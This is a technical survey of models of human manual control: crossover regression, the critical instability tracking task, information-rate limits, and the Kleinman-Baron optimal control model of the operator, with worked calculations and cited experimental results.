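For the double integrator, with a crossover frequency of 3.25 radians per second, a delay of 0.33 seconds and a target whose power is spread evenly up to 4 radians per second, the full error formula gives a typical error about 1.4 times the target's movement. If the person cuts the gain to a third, the ratio falls to about 1.1. Leaving the stick alone would reduce it to exactly 1. McRuer and Krendel also conclude that zero gain would in theory be best for such a target, but point out that a pilot needs some gain to keep control of the aircraft. The example slightly exaggerates the effect because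 it holds the delay fixed, whereas people shorten their delay when the target speeds up.

Researchers at Delft have studied the effect again, first Beerens, Damveld and colleagues in *Investigation into Crossover Regression in Compensatory Manual Tracking Tasks* (2009), and later van der El and colleagues. Van der El's team had nine students control a double integrator with targets of the same three bandwidths as in 1965. Each run lasted 128 seconds, and the students repeated every condition until their performance was stable over five runs.

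Most earlier experiments with a double integrator found regression between 3 and 4 radians per second, but these students regressed at 2.5. Their crossover frequency was only about 2.5 with the slowest target, compared with about 3.5 in similar studies. By the 0.8 rule, regression should begin around 2 radians per second, so the early onset fits the rule. Van der El and colleagues tentatively blame the low crossover frequency on a weak extra disturbance, which they added to separate the students' responses to different signals.

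Between the slowest target and the middle one, the students roughly halved their gain but doubled the time constant of their lead. This left the crossover frequency almost unchanged and increased the phase margin. With the fastest target, they raised the gain by about a quarter and cut the lead back to its original value, and the crossover frequency clearly fell for the first time. The rule predicts the behavior of the whole loop better than it predicts how a person adjusts gain and lead to produce it.

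Regression makes tracking scores easy to misread. An operator whose stick movements become weaker as the task gets harder may look tired or inattentive, although the weaker response is the better one. Urging such a person to try harder could make the error larger. (The pattern belongs to compensatory displays, and people adapt differently when they can see the target itself.)

### What lead costs the person

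When a machine requires the operator to supply lead, this has several drawbacks, the most direct of which is added delay. McRuer and Krendel put the extra time needed to respond to the speed of the error at about a fifth of a second, and to its acceleration at more than half a second. In the 1965 fits, moving from an integrator to a double integrator nearly doubled the delay and cut the crossover frequency by almost a third. With the fitted gains, the shortest period at which feedback could reduce a disturbance rose from about 1.7 seconds to about 2.7.

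People also add more noise to their control when they have to supply lead. In the formulas that McRuer and Krendel fitted to several experiments, the power of the remnant relative to that of the error is roughly nine times as high at the lowest frequencies when the person has to supply a large lead, but about the same at high frequencies with or without lead. The stick movements also tend to become separate pulses instead of a smooth response.

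Test pilots use the Cooper-Harper scale to grade how an aircraft handles, from excellent to uncontrollable. Many of its grades depend on how much the pilot has to compensate for the aircraft's behaviour. McRuer and Krendel found that, of the features of the pilot's response, lead at low frequencies and gain near crossover affected ratings most. Pilots gave extremely poor ratings to aircraft that required them to respond to the error's acceleration, as a triple integrator would, and they could not keep up that response for long. McRuer and Krendel conclude that aircraft designers should never rely on it.

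Ratings are subjective, so one experiment tried to measure the effort by giving pilots a second task. While tracking with the element under test, the pilot also had to stabilize a separate unstable element. The apparatus made this second element more unstable whenever the error on the main task was below a set limit, and less unstable whenever the error was above it. The difficulty settled at a level the pilot could just cope with. Dividing this level by the highest one the pilot could manage with full attention gives a measure of spare capacity from zero to one, where zero means the main task uses all of the pilot's capacity.

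At the best stick sensitivity for each element, spare capacity fell almost linearly as the ratings got worse. This is useful evidence that the ratings reflect something real, because an operator who keeps the error small but has no spare capacity will do badly when anything else goes wrong, and a tracking score alone would not reveal that. However, the measure depends on the second task competing for the same abilities as the first, so it may not show how much capacity remains for talking on the radio or planning a route.

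Researchers have more recently looked for signs of workload in the tracking signals. Bachelder had earlier related workload to the product of the error's speed and the stick's speed. Bachelder and Aponso report that workload also correlates closely with how the loop's phase margin changes with frequency around crossover. That change depends on both the vehicle and the operator's compensation. They advise designers to build vehicles and displays that need as little compensation as possible, as the older ratings also suggest.

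### Where the model applies

The crossover law describes behavior near the crossover frequency. At lower frequencies, people lag more than the simple delay implies. McRuer and Krendel allow for this with an extra lag of α/ω radians, where α was 0.33 radians per second for the double integrator. The extra lag is 6 degrees at the crossover frequency of 3.25 radians per second, but 38 degrees at 0.5 radians per second. It seldom affects loop stability, because the gain is high at low frequencies. Individual pilots also have their own consistent habits at these frequencies. Well above crossover, the dynamics of the muscles and the stick dominate, so a study of vibration or a heavy control lever needs a model that includes them.

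The published figures are for trained operators at full attention, but in ordinary flight a pilot often ignores small deviations and corrects only when the aircraft has drifted too far. Such a pilot's average gain over time is much lower than the adjustment rules predict, and a model of separate corrections may fit better than one of continuous control.

The model also assumes that conditions stay the same long enough for the person's response to settle. It suits steady turbulence better than a sudden failure or a single large manoeuvre, for which McRuer and Krendel use other models. A person who has just started using a new controlled element may not yet supply the lag or lead that the model requires. The model also does not cover predictable targets, because the person can act before an error appears.

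The crossover model also holds only when the operator sees nothing but the error. For this reason, *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, by Mulder, Pool and colleagues, calls it severely limited as an account of realistic control. A driver, for example, can see the road ahead, which the model does not account for.

Most vehicles also require the operator to control more than one thing at a time. A pilot may have to hold pitch and roll together, or steer a flight path through the aircraft's attitude. Applying the one-loop figures to each axis separately is likely to overestimate what the pilot can do. *Dual-axis manual control* (Barendswaard, Pool and colleagues, 2019) lists poorer performance, unequal control of the two axes and crossfeed among the effects of tracking in two axes at once. Crossfeed means that an error in one axis leads to stick movements in the other, which a model of two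 independent loops leaves out.

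## How to find the fastest instability a person can hold

The operator of a stable machine can let go of the stick and wait if a disturbance is too fast to correct. If the machine is unstable, the error keeps growing after the operator lets go, and it may grow too quickly for anyone to stop. *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) introduced a test that finds the fastest instability a particular person can control.

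The operator tries to hold a dot on a fixed mark while a computer makes the controlled element, K/(s − λ), steadily more unstable by raising its divergence rate, λ. The score, which engineers call the critical instability, is the value of λ when the dot runs off the screen. An uncorrected error doubles every (ln 2)/λ seconds, which is about 0.12 seconds when λ is 6 per second.

The test needs no forcing function because the operator's own tremor and unsteadiness disturb the element enough, as Allen and Jex point out in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*. Nobody can hold a hand still enough to keep the error from growing, because at a λ of 6 an offset of a hundredth of a millimetre doubles ten times in 1.2 seconds, reaching about a centimetre.

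### Why the delay sets the limit

In Allen and Jex's version, K equals λ, so the dot's speed is λ(m + c), where m is the dot's distance from the mark and c is the stick's position, scaled so that c = −m stops the dot. Stopping the dot at a given distance from the mark therefore takes the same stick movement however unstable the element becomes.

Suppose the person responds in proportion to the error, with a gain g, after a delay of τ seconds:

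c(t) = −g·m(t − τ)

If g is less than one, the dot escapes even without a delay, because the stick never fully stops it. If g is too high, the delayed corrections overshoot by more each time. The unstable element lags by 180° − arctan(ω/λ), and the delay adds ωτ, so at the crossover frequency ωc

phase margin = arctan(ωc/λ) − ωcτ

For small values of ωc/λ, the arctangent is almost equal to ωc/λ itself, and for larger values it is always smaller. The phase margin is therefore less than ωc·(1/λ − τ), which is positive only if

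λτ < 1

If the condition holds, a low enough crossover frequency leaves some phase margin, so at least one gain will work. At the limit, the delay lasts 1.44 doubling times, and an error grows to 2.7 times its original size before its correction takes effect.

With a λ of 6, the delay has to be shorter than 0.167 seconds. McRuer and Krendel's fitted delay for an unstable element, 0.13 seconds, meets this condition and would in principle allow a λ of up to 7.7. The same equations show how little room the person has on the way there:

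| λ, per second | Doubling time | Gains that keep control | Largest possible phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 s | 1 to 5.4 | 34° |
| 4 | 0.17 s | 1 to 2.4 | 15° |
| 6 | 0.12 s | 1 to 1.4 | 4° |
| 7 | 0.10 s | 1 to 1.15 | 1° |

At a λ of 2, a person can respond weakly or strongly and still keep the dot on the screen. At 6, a response 10 per cent weaker than the middle of the workable range is still enough to keep it there, but one 25 per cent weaker is not. Even with the best gain, another 0.02 seconds of delay would use up the phase margin. The score therefore depends less on style or effort than an ordinary tracking score does. Jex and colleagues checked this by measuring describing functions, and found that the task constrained the operators as intended and that the score depended mainly on effective time delay.

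The table also shows why people lose control before λτ reaches one. Their gain and delay fluctuate from moment to moment, and near the limit a small fluctuation can make them lose control. The extra low-frequency lag, which seldom matters in a stable loop, also makes control harder here because the crossover frequency has to stay low. The test itself can introduce a small error in the other direction. If λ keeps rising while the dot is already escaping, the recorded score is slightly higher than the last value the person could hold, so laboratories that raise λ at different speeds may get slightly different scores.

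Allen and Jex compared the scores with delays measured during steady tracking of a less unstable element. The inverse of the delay was about 1.52 times the score, so λτ, the score times the delay, is about 0.66 when control fails. By this relation, a person with a delay of 0.13 seconds would score about 5 per second, a doubling time of 0.14 seconds. The true λτ may be lower, and so further from the ideal, because people may respond faster in the critical task than in steady tracking.

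### What lead could add

If the person also responds to how fast the error is changing, this lead adds arctan(ωcT) to the phase margin, where T is its time constant, and the condition becomes τ < 1/λ + T. T has to stay below 1/λ, because with a longer lead the loop gain would never fall below one at high frequencies, and the loop would be unstable at any gain. Lead can therefore raise the limit to at most λτ = 2.

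In theory, then, lead could double the score, but people need an extra fifth of a second to respond to the error's speed, which would lengthen a delay of 0.13 seconds to 0.33. The limit with lead would be 2/0.33, or 6.1 per second, compared with 7.7 without it. A small amount of lead may add less delay, and it raises the limit whenever its time constant is longer than the delay it adds. At a λ of 6, however, the time constant cannot exceed 0.17 seconds, so there isn't much to gain, and most people can do no better than something close to proportional control.

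Allen and Jex also used a second-order version of the task, in which an integrator follows the unstable element. The integrator reduces the phase margin by another 90 degrees. A proportional response then fails at any λ, because arctan(ωc/λ) is always less than 90 degrees. The person has to supply enough lead to cancel the integrator. The condition λτ < 1 then applies again, but τ is longer because supplying lead adds delay. With the 0.33 seconds that McRuer and Krendel fitted for a double integrator, the upper limit on λ is 3.0 per second, a doubling time of 0.23 seconds. Actual scores should be lower, for the same reasons as before.

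According to Allen and Jex, the first-order score mostly reflects nerve conduction and the arm muscles, while the second-order score also reflects the mental processing that lead requires. A drug that slows thought but not the arm should therefore lower the second-order score more than the first-order score.

None of these limits applies to every possible controller. A controller that uses its own recent stick movements to predict where the dot is now could exceed λτ = 1. The delay would still increase its error, because any new disturbance grows by a factor of exp(λτ) before the controller can respond to it.

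### Practice, spread and the 90-day test

The four men in Allen and Jex's study trained on the critical task for five weeks, in about thirty one-hour sessions, before spending 90 days sealed in a space-station simulator. All four reached stable scores within about 100 trials. Their scores covered the same range as those of the professional pilots and astronaut candidates the laboratory had tested earlier.

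During the confinement the men took the test three times a week. Each session had three first-order trials and five second-order trials, each lasting about a minute. The men kept much the same ranking throughout. The standard deviation left after accounting for differences between people and between weeks was only about 7 per cent of the average score. Scores kept rising slowly over the three months, except for one man's on the second-order task.

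In the steady tracking sessions, the critical score correlated at 0.86 with the inverse of the delay, 0.81 with phase margin and 0.80 with crossover frequency, but close to zero with the extra low-frequency lag. These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants a quick estimate of a person's tracking ability, but they come from only four people and seem to pool the first-order and second-order tasks, which differ greatly in delay. They are weaker evidence that the score would reflect a small week-to-week change in one person's delay.

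In the ninth week, all four men scored lower than in the week before. Other investigators found that the crew's mood had peaked in week 8, as they passed the halfway point. In week 9 it fell to its lowest level of the mission, hostility rose and the men reported less sleep. The drop in scores was too small to matter for the crew's work, and because sleep and mood changed together, nobody can tell which caused it. But the drop suggests that the test can detect changes a supervisor would miss.

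### Testing fitness for duty

The test takes one minute and its scores have little scatter, so it is a good candidate for checking whether someone is fit to work. Researchers have used it to look for impairment by alcohol, other drugs and lack of sleep. Because people differ consistently, an examiner should compare each person with their own earlier scores. If a person's single scores have a standard deviation of 7 per cent, a 10 per cent drop on one trial could easily be chance, but the same drop in the average of four trials would be almost three standard deviations.

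Practice makes it harder to compare a score with a baseline. One crewman's scores dipped early in the confinement and later rose well above his original baseline. If such a person came to work tired in the third month, he might still match his rested score from the first. The baseline therefore has to be recent. A normal score also doesn't measure judgement, since the task requires hardly any.

Jex and colleagues also proposed the unstable element for workload research, and the earlier experiment on pilots' spare capacity used it as a second task. Dukes and Sun, in *A Performance Measure for Manual Control Systems*, note that this extra work resembles nothing in a real cockpit. But they object to it because, in aircraft with several control loops, a single figure from a separate task doesn't help a designer weigh an improvement in one loop against an improvement in another. They instead put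 an adjustable filter into the loop under test and let it add lag until the error reached a set size. The filter's final setting showed how much more lag the pilot could tolerate in that loop.

Neuroscientists use the critical task because monkeys can learn it, which lets researchers record brain activity during continuous control. In their version, λ stays fixed for a six-second trial, and the critical value is the one at which half the trials succeed. People and two rhesus monkeys behaved much alike. As λ increased, their hands followed the cursor with less lag and mirrored its movements more closely. On some trials they kept bringing the cursor back to the centre, and on others they only slowed its drift. Slowing the drift can be enough to succeed in a six-second trial, so scores from this version are not interchangeable with those from a version in which λ rises steadily.

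### How many bits an unstable element demands

An unstable element also requires a minimum flow of information. Suppose a controller knows the dot's position to within a millimetre. One doubling time later it knows the position only to within two, and to get back to one it has to learn which half of the range contains the dot. The answer to such a yes-or-no question is one bit. The controller therefore needs at least one bit per doubling time, or

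λ/ln 2 bits per second

This result is the data-rate theorem. When λ is 6 per second, the minimum is 8.7 bits per second. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) shows that the minimum rises to (λ + σ)/ln 2 if the error must shrink as exp(−σt). When σ is 2 per second, that is 11.5 bits per second. Both figures assume that no outside disturbance adds to the uncertainty.

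The theorem can rule out a display before anyone tests it. If an operator looks once a second at a lamp that is either red or green, the lamp supplies at most one bit per second, and the operator cannot hold an element with a λ above 0.69, however quickly they move. A lamp that flashes when the error crosses a known threshold is better because the time of the flash also carries information. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that with a short enough delay, such signals can stabilize the element at any transmission rate above zero. The controller still receives the information the theorem requires, but part of it comes from the timing of the signals. In their scheme, this advantage disappears once the delay reaches one doubling time.

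Lupu, Sun and Mao, in *Information Rate of Human Manual Control of Unstable Systems*, compared the theoretical minimum with what people do. They had people balance a simulated pendulum with a joystick and estimated how much new information the joystick's speed carried each second. A shorter pendulum falls faster, so it has a higher λ:

| Pendulum length | λ, per second | Minimum rate | Estimated rate of the joystick signal |
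|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.86 | 1.2 bits/s | 2.6 bits/s |
| 6 m | 1.57 | 2.3 bits/s | 4.7 bits/s |
| 3 m | 2.21 | 3.2 bits/s | slightly less than at 6 m |

With the two longer pendulums, the estimated rate was about twice the minimum. With the shortest, the minimum rose but the estimate did not, and people often dropped the pendulum before the 60 seconds were over. Lupu and colleagues suggest that an operator nears their limit as the two rates converge. However, the estimate includes every irregular movement of the joystick, even those that don't help balance the pendulum. It is also least reliable for the shortest pendulum, where the limit appears, because those trials ended early and supplied the least data. *Information-Transmission Rates in Manual Control of Unstable Systems With Time Delays* (Lupu, Sun and colleagues, 2015) extended the comparison by deriving minimum rates for loops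 with a delay.

### Whether human throughput is the limit

Psychologists began to measure human performance in bits soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces the work to Hick, who found in 1952 that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies a constant rate in bits per second. Fitts then applied the idea to movement by expressing in bits how difficult a target is to hit and dividing that by the movement time.

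Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected such measurements and estimated human throughput at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for instance, produces ten characters a second, each carrying only about one bit because English text is so predictable. The rates they list range from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses to 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Other estimates are lower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with a mouse achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity for selecting what to process at 3 to 4 bits per second.

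The theorem's bit rate and a person's throughput measure different things, even though a throughput of 10 bits per second would allow a λ of at most 6.9, which is close to what the delay allows. The theorem gives the least information about the dot that a controller must receive, while throughput is the rate at which a person makes distinctions that count in a given task. Pushing slightly harder in the critical task moves the dot, but pressing a key slightly harder, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains, adds nothing to a typist's rate because the text stays the same.

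It is also doubtful that the figure of 10 covers this kind of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Steadying a dot after a hundred practice trials is probably more like walking than typing.

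The second-order task gives another reason to think that delay sets the limit. Adding an integrator doesn't raise the minimum data rate, because an integrator doesn't make errors grow exponentially. If information rate set the limit, people could hold the same λ with or without the integrator. But the integrator requires the operator to supply lead, which lengthens the delay and lowers the calculated ceiling on λ from 7.7 to 3.0 per second. At that lower ceiling, the theorem's minimum data rate is only 4.3 bits per second.

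## How to model the operator as an optimal estimator and controller

The crossover model needs a set of adjustment rules to predict how a person will handle a new machine, and it works best with one display and one loop. Around 1970, David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison, engineers at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, tried to build a model that didn't need these rules. They assumed that a trained, motivated operator performs as well as possible given delayed and noisy perception, imprecise movement and a tendency to avoid moving the stick too fast. The analyst specifies these limits and the goal of the task, calculates the best possible controller, and uses its behaviour as the prediction. *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory* (Kleinman and Baron, 1971) sets out this approach, called the optimal control model, in full.

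### From the screen to the stick

The calculation starts with the machine's state, the list of quantities that determine what it will do next for given inputs. The state equation says how they change:

dx/dt = A·x + b·u + w

Here x is the state, u is the stick position and w is random noise. A describes how the state changes by itself, and b how the stick changes it. In Kleinman and Baron's integrator task the state consists of a disturbance d and the error e:

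dd/dt = −2d + w

de/dt = d + u

The disturbance varies slowly, with most of its power below 2 radians per second, and adds to the speed that the stick gives the dot.

The person sees the error and, the model assumes, also how fast it is changing, but not its acceleration. Observation noise corrupts both readings, and they arrive after a delay τ. If y stands for what the screen shows and v for the noise, the person perceives

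yp(t) = y(t − τ) + v(t − τ)

The best way to use such readings is a Kalman filter, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it as readings come in. It needs an internal model, which is a representation of how the machine responds and how the disturbance behaves. If z is the estimate of the state τ seconds ago, then

dz/dt = A·z + b·u(t − τ) + G·(yp − ŷ)

where ŷ is the reading that the estimate implies. The first two terms move the estimate forward as the internal model says the state should move. The last term corrects it by a fraction of the surprise. The gain G is high when the display is clear and the disturbance strong, and low when the display is noisy.

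This estimate is out of date by τ seconds, so a predictor runs the internal model forward over the delay, taking into account the stick movements already made. In the earlier example with a 0.4-second delay, where the dot's swings kept growing, a person with a predictor would allow for movement already under way. The dot would start back at the same speed but then slow down, and 0.4 seconds later it would be 1.4 millimetres from the mark, with no overshoot. Prediction cannot help with a disturbance that arrived within the last τ seconds, because the person has not yet perceived any effect of it.

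The controller multiplies the up-to-date estimate x̂ by a set of feedback gains, L, to get a command. Motor noise, vm, makes the command imprecise, and the neuromuscular lag, τN, smooths it:

τN·du/dt + u = −L·x̂ + vm

Kleinman and Baron found that the model failed without motor noise as a second source of randomness. Without it, the filter would have an exact record of the stick and could perfectly estimate any quantity that depended on the stick alone, however bad the display.

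For the three basic elements, they used these values:

| | Pure gain | Integrator | Double integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.15 s | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| Neuromuscular lag | 0.11 s | 0.08 s | 0.10 s |
| Observation noise | −20 dB | −20 dB | −20 dB |
| Motor noise | −25 dB | −25 dB | −25 dB |

Each noise figure is the ratio of the noise power at each frequency to the mean square of the signal it corrupts. The ratio is 0.01 at −20 decibels and about 0.003 at −25. Both noises therefore grow with the signal, so the operator reads a large error less precisely than a small one.

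### How the cost produces lag, gain and lead

The gains L are those that minimize a cost, the long-run average of

q·e² + r·u² + g·(du/dt)²

The weights q, r and g express how much the operator minds errors, large stick positions and fast stick movements. In a simple tracking task, where the operator is told to keep the error small, q is one and r is zero. The analyst then adjusts g until the neuromuscular lag is about 0.1 seconds. Kleinman and Baron leave open whether g represents the limits of the muscles or a trained pilot's reluctance to jerk the stick.

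The penalty does more than slow the hand. Without delay, noise or any new disturbance, the best way to remove an error can be worked out by hand, taking K as one:

| Controlled element | Best response | What the stick follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pure gain | du/dt = −e/τN | The accumulated error |
| Integrator | τN·du/dt + u = −e/(2τN) | The error |
| Double integrator | τN·du/dt + u = −(e + 4τN·de/dt)/(8τN²) | The error and its speed |

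These are the lag, gain and lead that the crossover law requires, but here they all come from minimizing one cost function instead of from a separate rule for each machine. With a pure gain, for example, the cost function penalizes fast stick movement, so the best controller moves the stick at a speed proportional to the error, and the stick's position is therefore proportional to the accumulated error. With a double integrator and a lag of 0.1 seconds, the lead has a time constant of 0.4 seconds.

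For the integrator, Kleinman and Baron set g to 0.00017, which gives a lag of 0.08 seconds and a gain of about 6.2 per second. With delay and noise included, the crossover frequency is about 4.8 radians per second. In the 1965 experiments it was 4.75, though with a different forcing function.

### Divided attention as extra noise

A person who watches two displays gets less information from each, which the model represents by raising the observation noise. If the eye spends a fraction f of the time on a display and peripheral vision adds nothing, the average noise power is the full-attention value divided by f. Halving the attention therefore doubles the noise, from −20 to −17 decibels.

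The eye also sees nothing useful while it moves between displays, and Kleinman and Baron estimate that each move takes 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. Suppose an operator looks at each of two displays once a second and loses 0.1 seconds on each move. That leaves 0.8 seconds for looking. If the operator splits it equally, each display gets 40 per cent of the time, so the noise on each is 2.5 times as high as with full attention, which brings it to −16 decibels.

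The effect on the estimate is milder. For a quantity that drifts at random, the mean-square error of a Kalman filter grows with the square root of the noise power. The typical estimation error on each display therefore rises by about 26 per cent. (In a real loop the rise is larger, because worse control means larger errors, which in the model means more noise.)

If errors on one display matter four times as much as on the other, the best split is 57 per cent of the time on the important display and 23 per cent on the other. This lowers the total cost by only 7 per cent compared with an equal split, so an operator could divide attention quite badly and hardly notice.

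Levison, Elkind and Ward (1971) developed the attention model in *Studies of Multivariable Manual Control Systems*. In a test of the model, people controlled four independent integrators at once, looking directly at one display and seeing the other three peripherally. According to Baron, in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control*, the total error score rose from 1.7 when people did the four tasks one at a time to 4.1 when they did them together, close to the model's prediction of 4.2. But the score for the display they looked at directly rose from 0.11 to only 0.27, while the model predicted 0.49. Baron's explanation is that different ways of sharing attention gave nearly the same total, so people had no reason to find the best one.

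The model therefore predicts how much adding a task will degrade overall performance more reliably than it predicts which task will suffer. Baron also reports that it correctly predicted that extra tasks increase the operator's remnant, lower the gain and add lag at high frequencies.

Because the estimator is separate from the feedback gains, it can also describe someone who only watches. The analyst replaces the gains with a rule for deciding when something is wrong. Gai and Curry did this for pilots monitoring an automatic landing approach, and Baron says their predicted times to detect a failure agreed well with the observed times.

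### Which results were predictions

Baron's overview compares the model's mean-square scores with measured ones for the three basic elements and for the pitch and roll of a high-performance aircraft:

| Task | Error, measured | Error, model | Stick, measured | Stick, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gain | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Integrator | 0.13 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.83 |
| Double integrator | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
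| Aircraft pitch | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
| Aircraft roll | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.080 | 0.086 |

The model also reproduced the describing functions and the remnant of the first three tasks, averaged over three or four people. But this agreement comes partly from fitting. Kleinman and Baron got the usual motor noise by matching the model to simple tracking data, and they chose a lag of 0.08 seconds for the integrator because it agreed slightly better than 0.1. Still, the comparison shows that nearly the same limits work for machines that require very different responses.

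Baron and Kleinman tested the model on a harder task in *Prediction and Analysis of Human Performance in a VTOL Hover Task*. They used data from simulator experiments by Vinje and Miller, in which a pilot tried to hold a vertical take-off aircraft over one spot in gusty air. Vinje and Miller had varied the aircraft's pitch damping, its response to speed and its drag. Baron and Kleinman kept the delay, lag and noise values from the one-axis experiments.

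Baron and Kleinman could not reuse the earlier cost function. Pilots were told to minimize position error, but they had to pitch the aircraft to move it, and they presumably disliked pitching it fast. So Baron and Kleinman added a penalty on pitch rate and chose its weight from the pilot's measured scores in the standard version of the aircraft. For that version, the typical position error was 1.16 feet, and the model gave 1.08. This agreement again partly reflects fitting, because the weight came from the same data.

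The other eight versions are the real test because the pilot model stayed the same. Baron and Kleinman report good agreement in all but three. With the least pitch damping, the model overestimated every score, by up to 25 per cent. With the most drag, it gave a typical position error of 2.1 feet, but the measured error was 2.9 feet. It also did less well when the aircraft's pitch did not respond to speed, and Baron and Kleinman suspected that the motor noise was too low in that case.

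They then improved the first two cases by changing the model. Cutting the observation noise to −23 decibels brought the low-damping scores within 10 per cent, and they interpreted the lower noise as a sign that the pilot was working harder. Raising the pitch-rate weight from 400 to 1,000 changed the high-drag position error to 2.5 feet. The explanations are plausible because pilots had rated the low-damping and high-drag versions poorly, but the improved figures are not predictions, since the model was adjusted after the first comparison.

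Baron describes a study in which Kleinman and Killingsworth calculated how pilots would flare and land a short take-off aircraft before they compared the results with test data, and the agreement was very good.

### Where it differs from the crossover law

The two approaches mostly agree about frequencies near crossover. In the standard hover case, the optimal control model gave crossover frequencies of 3.2 radians per second for pitch and 1.1 for position. Vinje and Miller had fitted a crossover-type model to the same scores and got 3.1 and 1.0. But the phase margin for pitch was 30 degrees in one model and 8 in the other. An engineer would consider the first loop usable and the second close to oscillation. Nobody had measured the pilot's frequency response, so the data don't show which is right.

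Away from crossover, the optimal control model predicts more than the crossover law does. It predicts the remnant, the size of the error including the remnant, and the high-frequency peak in the person's response, near the arm's frequency limit. The crossover law requires separate measurements or formulas for all three, but it needs only two numbers and can be worked out by hand.

Unstable elements bring out a deeper difference. Without lead or prediction, delay alone caps the divergence rate at λτ = 1. The optimal control model includes a predictor, so the cap has to come from noise. Suppose that the person uses only the dot's position, that the stick obeys perfectly and that nothing else disturbs the dot. The filter's mean-square error is then 2λV, where V is 0.01π times the mean-square distance of the dot from the mark. Over the delay, this error grows by a factor of exp(2λτ). Control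 is possible only if the result is smaller than the mean-square distance itself:

0.02π·λ·exp(2λτ) < 1

With a delay of 0.13 seconds, the calculated limit is a λ of 4.7 per second, close to the value of about 5 from Allen and Jex's measured relation between delay and critical score. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the person's view of the dot's speed, which would raise the limit, and motor noise and lag, which would lower it. But it shows that a person with an excellent internal model could still lose control at about the observed point. If the person gives the task only half their attention, the noise doubles and the limit falls to 3.3 per second.

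### Objections to the model

Critics can object that the model has many parameters. Even for the integrator task, it needs a delay, a lag, a motor noise and two observation noises, so different settings may fit the same recording equally well. Kleinman and Baron admit that researchers can hardly distinguish motor noise from observation noise in experiments.

The problem is clearest in how the model uses the display. The model has one response to the error, h1, and another to the error's rate of change, h2. But the rate of change follows from the error, so a recording can determine only the combination h1 + s·h2, where s denotes taking the rate of change. Infinitely many pairs of h1 and h2 give the same combination, and only the assumption that the operator is optimal determines which pair the model uses.

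The usual reply is that the parameter values hardly change between tasks, so the analyst has little freedom to adjust them. This is a good defence of the hover predictions, which used values from elsewhere, but it does little to justify fitting all the parameters to one pilot's data and then treating the fitted values as a diagnosis of that pilot's eyes, muscles or effort.

At low frequencies, people also lag more than the model predicts. Lancraft and Kleinman, in *A Comparison of Motor Submodels in the Optimal Control Model*, tried to correct this by having the modeled operator command the speed of the stick instead of its position. This reproduced the extra lag but made the predictions very sensitive to the noise settings. Giving the modeled operator feedback on the stick's position and movement reduced the sensitivity. However, this feedback was necessary for the double integrator but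 not for the integrator, and they had no rule for deciding in advance when to include it, so the change improved the fit but made the model less useful for prediction. The low-frequency error matters little for fast disturbances, but it makes the model's predictions for slow drift doubtful.

A third objection is that the standard version assumes the operator's internal model is perfect. Baron accepts that this assumption works for trained operators but causes problems with beginners. It also causes problems when a machine has just failed, because the operator's internal model still describes the machine as it was before the failure. Motor noise can only partly represent this ignorance, because it is random and the errors caused by a wrong internal model are systematic.

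A good match also does not show that the brain contains a Kalman filter. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) notes that such models mainly represent the operator's behaviour, not the underlying physiological or psychological structure. *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control* distinguishes two kinds of internal model. Forward models predict the movement that a command will produce, and inverse models find the command for a desired movement. The filter and predictor use a forward model, and the feedback gains act as an inverse model.

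The most serious objection is that almost any behaviour is optimal for some cost function. Kleinman and Baron describe an early experiment in which people came close to the optimal controller for a stated cost function, and the researchers explained the remaining differences by supposing that people had minimized a slightly different function. If theorists can always adjust the cost function in this way, no experiment can refute the assumption of optimality. The high-drag hover case has the same weakness, and Baron calls choosing a cost function for realistic tasks a major problem.

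A modeller can infer the cost function from one set of data and test it on another. After studies of reaching had found that people's costs were not quite quadratic, Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, reconstructed a cost function from the tracking of 24 people to study whether such functions generalize across tasks. An inferred cost can combine several terms. For one typical person in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, energy made up 58 per cent of the cost of arm movements and joint acceleration 28 per cent, with several smaller terms.

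Measuring one of the limits independently is a stronger check. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, used a model with action costs to estimate how precisely people saw a target they were tracking, and compared the result with a standard test of vision. In a published correction, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) report that, for one model, the visual uncertainty estimated from tracking was 2.39 times that from the standard test at the higher contrasts. Either people see less well while they track, or some of what the model counts as visual uncertainty has another cause.

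### Later versions

In *Modified Optimal Control Pilot Model for Computer-Aided Design and Analysis*, Davidson and Schmidt (1992) made the model easier to use by removing the predictor and treating the delay as part of the machine. They approximated the delay by a ratio of two polynomials. The filter and gains then compensate for it, and the pilot can be written as an ordinary transfer function that design software can handle.

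On the integrator, the modified and original models both gave a typical error of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for people. A version with no delay gave 0.14, although other settings might have improved the match. On the pure gain, Davidson and Schmidt calculated an error of 0.27 for both models, compared with a measured 0.36, whereas the original publication had reported a close match. The two calculations may have used different descriptions of the disturbance, but the discrepancy shows how much a close match can depend on details of the set-up.

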